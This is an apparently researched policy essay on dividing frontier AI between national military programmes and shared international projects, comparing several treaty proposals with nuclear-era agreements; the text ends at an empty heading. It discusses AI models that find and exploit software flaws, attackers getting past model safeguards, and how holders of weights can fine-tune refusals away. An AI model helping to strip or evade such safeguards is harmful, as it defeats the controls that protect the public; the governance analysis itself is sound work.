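# Dividing frontier AI between national military programmes and shared international civilian projects

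## What would countries share, and what would they keep?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Under some plans for governing them, states would do part of the work jointly, under shared control (the *pooled function*), and each would keep its defence and intelligence work under its own control (the *retained function*). These plans are based on the nuclear agreements of the 1950s, chiefly the American Atoms for Peace programme and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, through which governments shared civilian nuclear technology but kept weapons under national control. Whether this approach suits AI depends largely on what a model is and on who can do what with it.

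### How a frontier model is made

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to a model: data, algorithms and computing power. Developers first settle the design and gather the data. During the main training run, thousands of specialised chips then process a vast body of text and other material, adjusting the numbers inside the model step by step until it predicts that material well. Those numbers, called *weights*, hold what the model has learned and are stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

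The main run produces the *base model*. Developers then adapt it, partly through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of data to change what the model does. According to Sastry and colleagues, this later work typically needs far less computing than the main run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a team of more than 30 people, attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though larger initial runs still help. Civilian and military work are harder to separate because the step that uses the most computing produces a model with no fixed purpose, which can then be adapted to a particular job with comparatively little computing.

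Large programs, for example, contain flaws that let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading patients' records. Defenders look for these flaws to repair, or "patch", them, while attackers look for the same flaws to write *exploits*, code that uses a flaw to break in. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at both.

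Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases.

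The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, suggested where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up the result. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. When a run succeeded, its report included a sample exploit and the steps to reproduce it, which is exactly what both a maintainer repairing the program and an intruder trying to break in would want.

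### The hospital and the spy agency

*Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) reports that Epic, whose software has nearly 44 percent of the American market for acute-care health records, used Mythos to check its own product for security flaws. The company learned that intruders could have reached patients' data undetected, and it paused some product development to make the repairs. Other models can do this work too. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Google credits its Gemini 4 Argon with finding a critical flaw in hospital software used around the world.

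Offensive use is harder to document. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relays a Financial Times story that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, uses Mythos for offensive work, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency to help adapt it. The story relies on unnamed sources, who did not know whether the engineers had taken part in any live operation. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first used the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began to explore attacks. A flaw in Microsoft's software makes the agency's own side vulnerable but also offers a way into the systems of everyone else who runs it, so the search alone does not show whether the agency wants to fix flaws or exploit them.

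The defenders' work can even help attackers who have no access to the model. Once a vendor has released a patch and disclosed the flaw, attackers can target everyone who has not yet installed it, as *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains. Hospitals are among the slowest to install patches, because they have little money for it and the work disrupts care. A computer scientist told Hook that a hospital, unlike a bank, cannot shut a system down for an hour to update it. But once a flaw is repaired, it stays repaired. For example, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found 271 flaws with Mythos and fixed them, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*

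### Using a model and holding its weights

Many users of a frontier model never access its weights. They send requests to the company's servers, which run the model and return its answers. Because the company handles all these requests, it can apply *model safeguards*: refusals, filters, monitoring and user checks that limit what a deployed model will do.

Anthropic has built two products on this basis. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two sets of conditions. When a member of the public asks Fable about certain dangerous topics, a weaker model answers instead, which happens on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos, with those safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic kept this arrangement in the November 2026 versions. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*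 (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to a verification programme for the less restricted product.

The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers got past model safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A company that runs the model can watch for such attempts, tighten the filters and close the account, but it can do none of this once somebody else has the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared research aims, treats the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove. The Consensus is referring to public release, but a copy in a defence ministry's own data centre raises the same problem, because the ministry could fine-tune the refusals away without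 any outsider seeing it.

### Two forms of sharing

In the more ambitious version of the idea, member states develop civilian frontier models together, while their armed forces and intelligence services work in national programmes. In the more modest version, states share only safety research (how to test, monitor and control AI systems), and all development stays national, whether by a government or by a company under its laws.

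The most obvious reason to build together is cost. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) Few governments could afford that alone. Forethought also thinks a project run by several governments would have more legitimacy than a purely American one and would put tighter limits on what any single country could do with the result. If the joint project replaced several rival ones, its developers would have less reason to race, more time to deal with risks, and less pressure to build dangerous military applications.

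Dependence is a further reason for states without their own frontier developer. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to all users by November, but a foreign hospital that relied on one of the restricted models for its defence would have learned how quickly another government could take it away.

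Forethought is tentative about all this and also lists drawbacks. A joint project would be more bureaucratic and might fall behind its competitors. More participants would make secrets harder to keep. The host country might seize the project once it had succeeded, so Forethought proposes giving every founding member a kill switch and splitting the encrypted weights into parts that no one country could assemble. The split version has a further problem, because the argument about racing assumes that the joint project has a near-monopoly on frontier development. If each member keeps a national military programme that trains its own frontier models, the race can continue there, and the members will have pooled the work they were perhaps least likely to fight over.

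Countries would keep the military part to themselves mostly for secrecy. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, borrows two terms from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily other states can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and *integration* is how deeply the technology runs through both the military and the civilian economy. Where integration is high, an inspector checking one use is likely to see weaknesses in the other. Hickey judges general-purpose models to be highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are mostly hard to tell apart. Exposure is a serious problem for an agency that collects software flaws, because an exploit tends to lose its value once the software's owner learns of the flaw and fixes it. If the agency ran its searches on shared servers, it could reveal to its partners which programs it was studying,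 and perhaps what it had found.

Sharing only safety research requires much less of states. They need not hand over weights or agree on who runs the data centres, and each gains if the others' models are less likely to cause an accident or help a criminal. The Singapore Consensus makes this argument about openly released models, calling their misuse a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders. But sharing only safety research leaves the other motives mostly unmet, since it does little to spread the cost of training and does not oblige anyone to slow down.

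### Where a dividing line could run

Either form of plan needs a rule for deciding whether an activity is shared or national. The rule could be based on the activity's declared purpose, the contents of the model weights, the conditions of access, or the type of research.

A rule about purpose is the simplest to write. Members promise to use the shared model only for peaceful purposes, so Epic may search its own software for flaws, but the NSA may not search an adversary's. However, both would type much the same request. Hickey finds this ambiguity at every stage of a model's life cycle. The computing power that runs a climate model can run a military simulation, and a model for medical diagnosis can be adapted to triage the wounded on a battlefield. A purpose clause therefore depends heavily on good faith, or on someone being able to see what the user does after getting the answer.

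States might instead try to build a shared model that cannot do military work. Developers could leave selected material out of the training data (*data filtering*) or change the finished model so that it loses selected knowledge (*unlearning*). These limits would hold even if a member took the weights, unless it could easily train the missing capability back in. This approach looks unlikely to work for software flaws, because Carlini and colleagues found that the skills of exploiting and repairing them emerged together from general coding ability. Making a model too weak to threaten an adversary's network might therefore leave it unable to protect a hospital's. Other military knowledge may be easier to isolate.

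Countries could separate civilian from military use by controlling who has access to a model, without removing any of its capabilities. Fable and Mythos already work this way, with a company deciding who gets which. An international body could likewise give hospitals and software makers a version that helps with cyber defence, and either refuse intelligence agencies or admit them on other terms. This would work only if the body alone held the weights. Members would also have to trust whoever checks the users, because defenders get the fullest access, and an intelligence agency that protects its own networks also counts as a defender.

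The fourth line, the one the modest form relies on, separates kinds of research. States would share methods for testing and controlling models but keep methods for making them more capable to themselves. However, the Singapore Consensus lists among its priorities testing models before release for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm. For software flaws, such a test measures how well a model can break into systems when someone tries hard to make it do so. A safety institute needs that result to decide whether a release is safe, but the result would be of equal interest to an agency looking for a better hacking tool.

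A treaty could combine these lines, but all of them face the same difficulty with model weights. Sastry and colleagues contrast computing chips, which are physical goods that can be counted and withheld, with trained models, which are easy to copy and which one party can use without leaving less for another. While a chip is working for the hospital, the agency can't use it, but both can use the same weights at the same time. If one set of weights does both jobs, it is unclear what the states would be dividing.

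## Which plans exist, and where does each draw the line?

Plans for pooling AI work were mostly written to solve other problems: who controls the strongest models, who pays for them, and how to stop a race. Military use tends to come up in passing or as a worry about rivals. Some plans would have allied states build a frontier model together. Others would leave development with national governments and companies but put common limits on it. A few would pool security work, which states kept to themselves in the nuclear agreements.

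### Building one model together

In January 2026, Forethought proposed "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation. It is the most detailed of the joint projects and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other governments, including China's, and very large companies could buy in later. The project would own the models and hire one or more existing AI companies to develop them.

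Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would get 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%, which leaves 23% for later investors. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary of the plan, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. If the technology allows it, decrypting the divided weights would also require the agreement of six of the nine founders.

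Members could still train some models of their own. In Forethought's summary, they would ban every frontier training run outside the project, but the draft treaty requires approval only for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the size of a training run.) Above that limit, a member may train a model only if the project approves and can check that the model will not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. The dividing line therefore depends on the size of the training run and the model's capability, not on its purpose. A defence ministry could train a model to recognise targets without approval if it stayed under the limit, while a group of hospitals would have to apply to exceed it.

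Forethought writes more about military rivalry than about military use of the project's AI. It hopes that a project with a secure lead could favour uses of AI with less military value and ban some especially dangerous ones. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of outside countries that stop frontier training. But the draft treaty has no clause on whether a member's armed forces or intelligence agencies may use the shared model. Deployment counts as a major decision, so members would presumably have to vote on such use, quite possibly during a crisis.

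Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already proposed a joint project in which the allies have less say. The US government would most likely make the decisions. Allied governments and companies would negotiate terms before joining. After that, they could raise concerns or leave, but they would have no vote.

The partnership would grow in five phases. In the first, members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. In the second, they use those chips to train one frontier model, with thorough risk assessments, and share access to it. If that goes well, in the third phase they pay for a bigger cluster and training run, and decide every one to two years whether to continue. In the fourth, the remaining private and national projects join because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively.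 In the fifth, the partnership agrees to arms-control-style monitoring with rivals such as China, which it would not admit as members.

Belfield leaves two options open for the finished model. The partnership could run it centrally and let users in every member country send requests, or it could transfer the weights securely to licensed entities in each country, which would fine-tune the model and offer it to others. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that licence holders did not copy the model or fine-tune it in ways that gave it dangerous capabilities. A licence holder may be a public agency, and the proposal does not exclude defence ministries.

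Belfield's plan would let soldiers use the shared model. It calls for the project to be "peaceful", but only in the sense that it should not provoke instability or war. Belfield doubts the popular comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics, and prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. In that programme, allies paid in tiers for access and technology, while the United States got first use and the greatest defence benefit. The plan's fourth phase might even reduce the military work that members keep for themselves, because if the best chips all go to the partnership, a member's separate military programme can't train at the frontier, at least until the partnership passes on its older chips.

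Both of these projects depend on American leadership. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a project for "bridge powers", countries with plenty of researchers, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier on their own. The members would pool all three. They could, for example, train the main model together and leave companies in each country to adapt it and build applications on it. The founders would decide who holds the weights. They could license the model, have a central body run it, release it openly, or combine these options. The paper assumes licensing, but only as an illustration.

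They are unusually frank about military use. They expect the partnership to strengthen its members' military capabilities even if it never takes the lead, and count this among the benefits. They also note that the licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, prohibits most military applications, and argue that defence planning should not depend on a model whose owner can refuse or withdraw permission. The same argument counts against a peaceful-purposes clause in the partnership itself. If the members' armed forces could not use the shared model, they would have to go back to American or Chinese suppliers, or build a weaker model at home.

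In August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who had each worked on the Blueprint or commented on it, restated the case in *Access is Not Safety*. They add energy to the list of things to pool and cite that summer's events as evidence. On 2 June, Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Mythos 5. The American order against foreign users came ten days later and remained in force until 1 July. They add that even reliable access would give Europe no influence over how developers train and control the models. They mention a loss of military credibility as one possible consequence of falling behind. They do not discuss whether armed forces could use the partnership's model, although NATO was among the users that lost access in their main example.

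### Common limits on national development

Less ambitiously, countries could keep developing AI separately under rules they all accept. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to propose three commitments. Members would hold frontier developers in their territory to common safety standards, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips, and perhaps cloud computing and risky model weights, away from states that refuse to join.

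Mostly private companies would keep training the models and holding the weights, with no joint development. Poorer members might get subsidised access to finished models, computing power to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe worries that a country could take chips and weights as its share and then leave the agreement with them. That is a reason to prefer giving members access to a model that runs elsewhere, because the provider can cut off that access.

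*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) summarises Eisenhower's original offer as help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up military uses. O'Keefe's bargain asks countries to accept safety rules but not to give up anything military. The agreement would not cover a model without dangerous capabilities, whoever used it. O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development, since states may be less willing to regulate models that they commission, modify or build themselves. A defence programme is the obvious case, because the government that is supposed to enforce the rules would also have a reason to bend them.

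*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies its limits to governments as well. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wants to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until researchers know how to do so safely. (David Abecassis is not the Adrien Abecassis of the Blueprint.) A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each state would promise not to carry out forbidden runs itself, so such a run at a secret defence laboratory would break the agreement just as one at a company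 would.

To make this enforceable, the parties would put every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into facilities that inspectors can monitor. An H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The parties would therefore pool inspection, while owners would keep their model weights, though the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of models trained under its supervision. Members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement.

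The technical body would check military data centres too, but it would adapt its checks to the sensitivity of each site, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at the most secret ones. Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they hold that the coalition must still verify that these chips are not used for forbidden work. They also concede that the agreement could suffer if some parties thought the different treatment was unfair.

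The draft would let existing models keep running, and anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the coalition. It would not stop an army from using an existing model to plan an attack. The rules on research have a similar gap. They restrict work that makes AI more capable in general and encourage narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, but they do not distinguish a robot that assists surgeons from one that carries ammunition.

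### Pooling the defence work

Zelikow and colleagues propose the reverse of the nuclear arrangement, with security work shared among allies while companies keep making commercial models under national regulation. The United States and its allies would study together what hostile states and criminals could do with the most advanced AI, and prepare countermeasures. The core would be a small coalition that grows out of the cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. China could join wider groups around the core, such as a group of chip suppliers, but not the core itself.

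The work in the core would be extremely sensitive, because to learn what an enemy could build, the coalition would probably have to train models to be capable of terrible harm, and perhaps add classified data to them. Zelikow and colleagues compare this with vaccine research, where scientists have to handle the pathogens they hope to defeat. Companies would supply the most advanced models, and governments would fine-tune or supplement them. The proposal does not settle which government would hold the resulting weights, or how the others could stop that government from using a model built to imitate an attacker to carry out a real attack.

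Zelikow and colleagues do set one boundary. They treat the American military's use of AI, including autonomous combat systems, as a separate question and leave it out. The allies would thus share their defences against hostile AI, while each would presumably keep its own military uses of AI to itself. But this boundary only limits the scope of the proposal, which gives no rule for a model that could serve either purpose. The safety institutes belong to civilian departments, the Department of Commerce in Washington and the science department in London. Zelikow and colleagues are inclined to leave these institutes in the lead, partly because this may help sustain political support across the coalition. Civilian leadership does little to clarify the boundary, however, because the institutes would still be doing security work.

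They are also wary of the nuclear comparison. They think it is too early to copy an arrangement that formally divides countries into "haves" and "have nots", because the supposed "haves" have not yet worked out their own principles and companies still control the technology. This is a fair objection to most of the plans here, since a government can hardly promise its allies a share of something it does not own.

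In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later co-wrote the Blueprint, suggested a related idea, a network of multilateral laboratories to work on defences against dangerous AI. Several laboratories under joint oversight would be harder for one government to seize than a single site. But each would have to secure its own copy of whatever it was studying, and a defensive model is likely to be useful to an attacker too.

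Among the proposals explicitly compared with Atoms for Peace, perhaps the closest to the original is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It describes a strategy in which a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain military superiority and offers the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that support the coalition. Amodei likened the offer loosely to Atoms for Peace. Scher and colleagues class the essay among the proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents. The strategy partly follows the 1950s pattern, with military power for the leaders and civilian benefits for everyone who cooperates. But the essay describes it only briefly and does not explain who would hold the weights or what would prevent a recipient from putting a shared model to military use.

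### The plans side by side

The table compares the six worked-out plans on the four possible dividing lines and on a fifth, the size of the training run, which two of them use. A dash means the plan does not use that line.

| Plan | Purpose | Contents of the weights | Access | Type of research | Size of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | – | Large national models must not be able to automate AI research | Members vote on deployment; outsiders get restricted use | – | Approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOP |
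| Belfield | – | No fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities | Central service or licensed entities | – | – |
| Abecassis and colleagues | – | – | Founders decide | – | – |
| O'Keefe | – | Stricter rules for models with dangerous capabilities | Export controls against non-members | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Possible exemptions for uses judged safe | – | Export controls against non-members | General advances restricted, narrow applications allowed | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
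| Zelikow and colleagues | Joint defence against hostile AI; military plans left out | – | Small circle of allies | Threat assessment and countermeasures shared | – |

None of the six plans separates civilian from military work by limiting the shared part to peaceful purposes. Zelikow and colleagues come closest, because they leave out national military plans, but the work they would pool is itself security work. Under the other five, a member's armed forces could use the shared model, or one of their own, on much the same terms as anyone else, unless the members decided otherwise.

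The drafters may have had good reason to avoid such a rule. The clearest example in these documents is the Llama licence, which bans most military uses. But Zelikow and colleagues reported in December 2024 that the Chinese army was using Llama 3, and Meta could not simply switch the model off because it had released the weights.

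## How did nuclear agreements separate civilian from military work?

Civilian and military nuclear work begin with the same materials. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* plants raise the share of uranium-235. Reactors turn some of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium, which *reprocessing* plants can extract chemically from the used fuel. Plutonium and enriched uranium can both fuel a power station, and a state with enough of either, in the right form, can build a bomb. In its 1965 inspection rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with making material for weapons.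 Governments still drew a line between civilian and military work in several agreements, but they put it in a different place each time.

### Safe and dangerous activities

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, did most of the work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself and leave the safe ones to states and companies. The consultants saw no hope in letting each country run dangerous plants under foreign inspection.

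The Acheson-Lilienthal report classified a nuclear activity as safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to making weapons, whatever the operator intended. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with slight changes could solve, one of three problems: finding the raw material, making plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. The dangerous activities included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were safe, so an army could have run such a reactor as freely as a hospital could.

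Power stations were harder to classify. The consultants wanted private companies to be able to run them, and thought this acceptable if the fuel was "denatured" and somebody supervised the reactor's design and operation. A state that seized the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. But the fuel would have to come from the authority's own dangerous plants, which would generate power as a by-product, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

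Denaturing fissile material means mixing in another isotope of the same element to make the material unsuitable for explosives but still usable in a reactor. Isotopes of an element have different atomic weights but behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. To recover the pure material, a state would need a plant like the one the Americans had built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but smaller.

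The public put rather too much faith in denaturing. To correct this, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, convened a dozen of its scientists, and the State Department released their statement on 9 April 1946. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but thought it unwise to count on even one year if a state might already have such a plant. They added that denaturing some materials would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. Oppenheimer, who had helped write the original report, signed the statement.

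Denaturing did not make plutonium unusable in weapons. The obvious denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time, as it does in commercial power stations. It emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. But the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium under the Nevada desert in 1962 and declassified the fact in 1977. The details are still in dispute. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used*, notes that the government released only a few facts about the test, including a yield of less than 20 kilotons.

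Denaturing worked better for uranium. Uranium-238 dilutes the uranium-235, and only an enrichment plant can separate the two. Most commercial reactors today run on fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Officials treat uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in weapons.

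Even the 20% line is now disputed. In June 2024 Kemp, Lyman and three co-authors published an article in *Science* on the weapons potential of uranium enriched to just below that level, the fuel for many planned reactors. The American Nuclear Society rebutted their concerns. Hruby (2025), then head of the US nuclear security agency, said publicly that both sides wanted the agency to evaluate the risk. The consultants of 1946 had warned that the line between safe and dangerous would not stay fixed, and wanted the international authority to have enough expertise to keep redrawing it.

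### Eisenhower's bank

The United States proposed a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, and interest in international control fell sharply, according to the Nuclear Policy 101 lecture notes (2021). The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency. The agency would store and guard the material, and allocate it for farming, medicine and especially electricity in regions short of power. Each government would keep whatever it did not contribute, including its bombs. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought a great virtue of the plan was that it could begin without a worldwide system of inspection, which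 would cause friction and suspicion.

Eisenhower's proposal would have separated material in the bank from the national stockpiles. Material in the bank could not also be in a warhead, and Eisenhower hoped that contributions would begin to reduce the stockpiles' destructive power. That would have happened only if states gave away more than they produced, and the speech proposed no limit on production. Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, reports in the 1987 article *Looking back* that Eisenhower also had an eventual freeze in mind.

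By 1957, when the IAEA started work, it was clear that the bank of nuclear material would not reduce the stockpiles. There was also little demand for its material. Uranium was in glut, though planners had expected it to be scarce, and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined. Countries that did want material could get it directly from a supplier, sometimes under American inspection and sometimes under none. The agency was also meant to collect and share secret nuclear know-how, but a UN conference in Geneva in 1955 had already made almost all of it public.

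The IAEA was meant to hold the world's spare fissile material, but according to Fischer's account, it became mainly an adviser and an inspector of material that belonged to others. It gave technical help to developing countries and promoted the use of radioisotopes, neither of which its statute mentions. In 1962 it carried out its first inspection, at a research reactor in Norway. American and Soviet views on inspection began to converge the following year, and between 1964 and 1971 the agency launched two comprehensive inspection systems.

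### Common ownership with a military exit

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed Euratom's *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957) on 25 March of that year. It gives a common body far more power over members' nuclear material than the IAEA has, but it does not bar members from building their own nuclear weapons. The few articles that set these terms are in Euratom's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

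Article 52 sets up a supply agency with the first option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the member states and the exclusive right to sign supply contracts, including those with foreign sellers. The agency may not favour or refuse customers because of how they plan to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition that an outside supplier has imposed. A weapons laboratory could therefore order uranium on the same terms as an electricity company, but a foreign seller such as the United States could insist on a contract clause restricting what the material was used for.

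Under Article 86 the Community owns *special fissile materials*, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. But Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to inspection, the supply agency's option and the health rules. Common ownership also covers only material under nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection that check for diversion, so it ends when material is withdrawn from inspection to become part of a weapon.

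Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the European Commission to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, so a user who declares a military purpose and keeps to it has diverted nothing. The Commission's inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If somebody refuses them entry, the president of the Court of Justice must decide within three days whether to compel it. The Commission can punish a company by putting it under outside administration for up to four months or by taking away its nuclear material.

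Article 84 exempts material intended for defence from inspection while it is being "specially processed" for that purpose, and afterwards while it is held in a military establishment under an operational plan. Until the special processing begins, the ordinary rules apply. Inspectors could follow a batch of plutonium through a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but not into the workshop that shapes it for a warhead. Since the treaty does not define special processing, the state that owns the workshop has some say over where inspection ends.

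Under Articles 24 to 27 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission gives a provisional secrecy grade to information from the Community's own research if disclosure could harm a member state's defence interests. It then sends the information to every member state. The governments have three months to respond, and the highest grade that any of them requests applies. After that, only a unanimous Council, on which all the governments sit, can change the grade. One state can therefore restrict the spread of a joint result to companies and the public, but it cannot keep the result from the other governments.

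Inventions from outside the joint programme get more protection. Member states must notify the Commission of patent applications on nuclear subjects, but the state of origin sets the secrecy grade. It can also stop the Commission from passing the contents to other members, though only for defence reasons. The state that demands secrecy is responsible for compensating the applicant for any damage, which gives it some reason not to classify everything.

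These terms suited France, the only one of the six working towards a bomb. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the peace treaty of 1947 barred Italy from having them. Jean Monnet, the French official behind much of early European integration, wanted Euratom to be purely peaceful, but many deputies in the National Assembly would not give up the military option. In July 1956 the prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured them that the treaty would leave France free to build weapons. French officials also hoped that their partners would help pay for an enrichment plant, and common inspection would let France watch the German nuclear industry. Article 84 allowed France to share the costs and oversight without giving up the bomb.

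### Military use without a bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides countries into five recognised nuclear-weapon states and the rest, which promise not to acquire nuclear explosives. The IAEA drew up a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, for the second group. A state that signs an agreement based on this model accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The safeguards serve only to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

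A submarine reactor falls between these two categories because it is military but does not explode. The NPT did not prohibit such military uses, so the committee that negotiated the model agreement wrote a procedure, paragraph 14, for taking material out of inspection (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation [VCDNP], 2023).

The state first tells the IAEA about the planned activity. It must make clear that the activity will not break any earlier promise, such as one to the supplier, to use the material only peacefully. It must also make clear that the material will not go into explosives while it is outside inspection. The state and the IAEA then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which nuclear safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspection resumes when the material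 returns to peaceful work.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it. The agency would know how much uranium had gone to the navy and how enriched it was, but could not check that it was still in the submarine. This matters most for the highly enriched uranium that fuels American and British submarines, because it could also be used in a bomb.

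The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspection. The United States volunteered for it in an agreement reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says the United States did so largely to show other countries that inspection would not put their nuclear facilities at an economic disadvantage. The offer covers nuclear material in all American facilities except those associated with activities of "direct national security significance".

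The United States' agreement with the IAEA separates civilian from military work by site. The United States supplies the list of eligible facilities and can remove one at any time. Inspectors therefore don't have to determine what each kilogram of material is for, but they also learn less. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, from Nuclear Engineering International, quotes the IAEA's finding that in the five nuclear-weapon states that year, material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. A state could move civilian material into its weapons programme without contradicting this finding, as long as it followed the procedure.

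### How inspectors count

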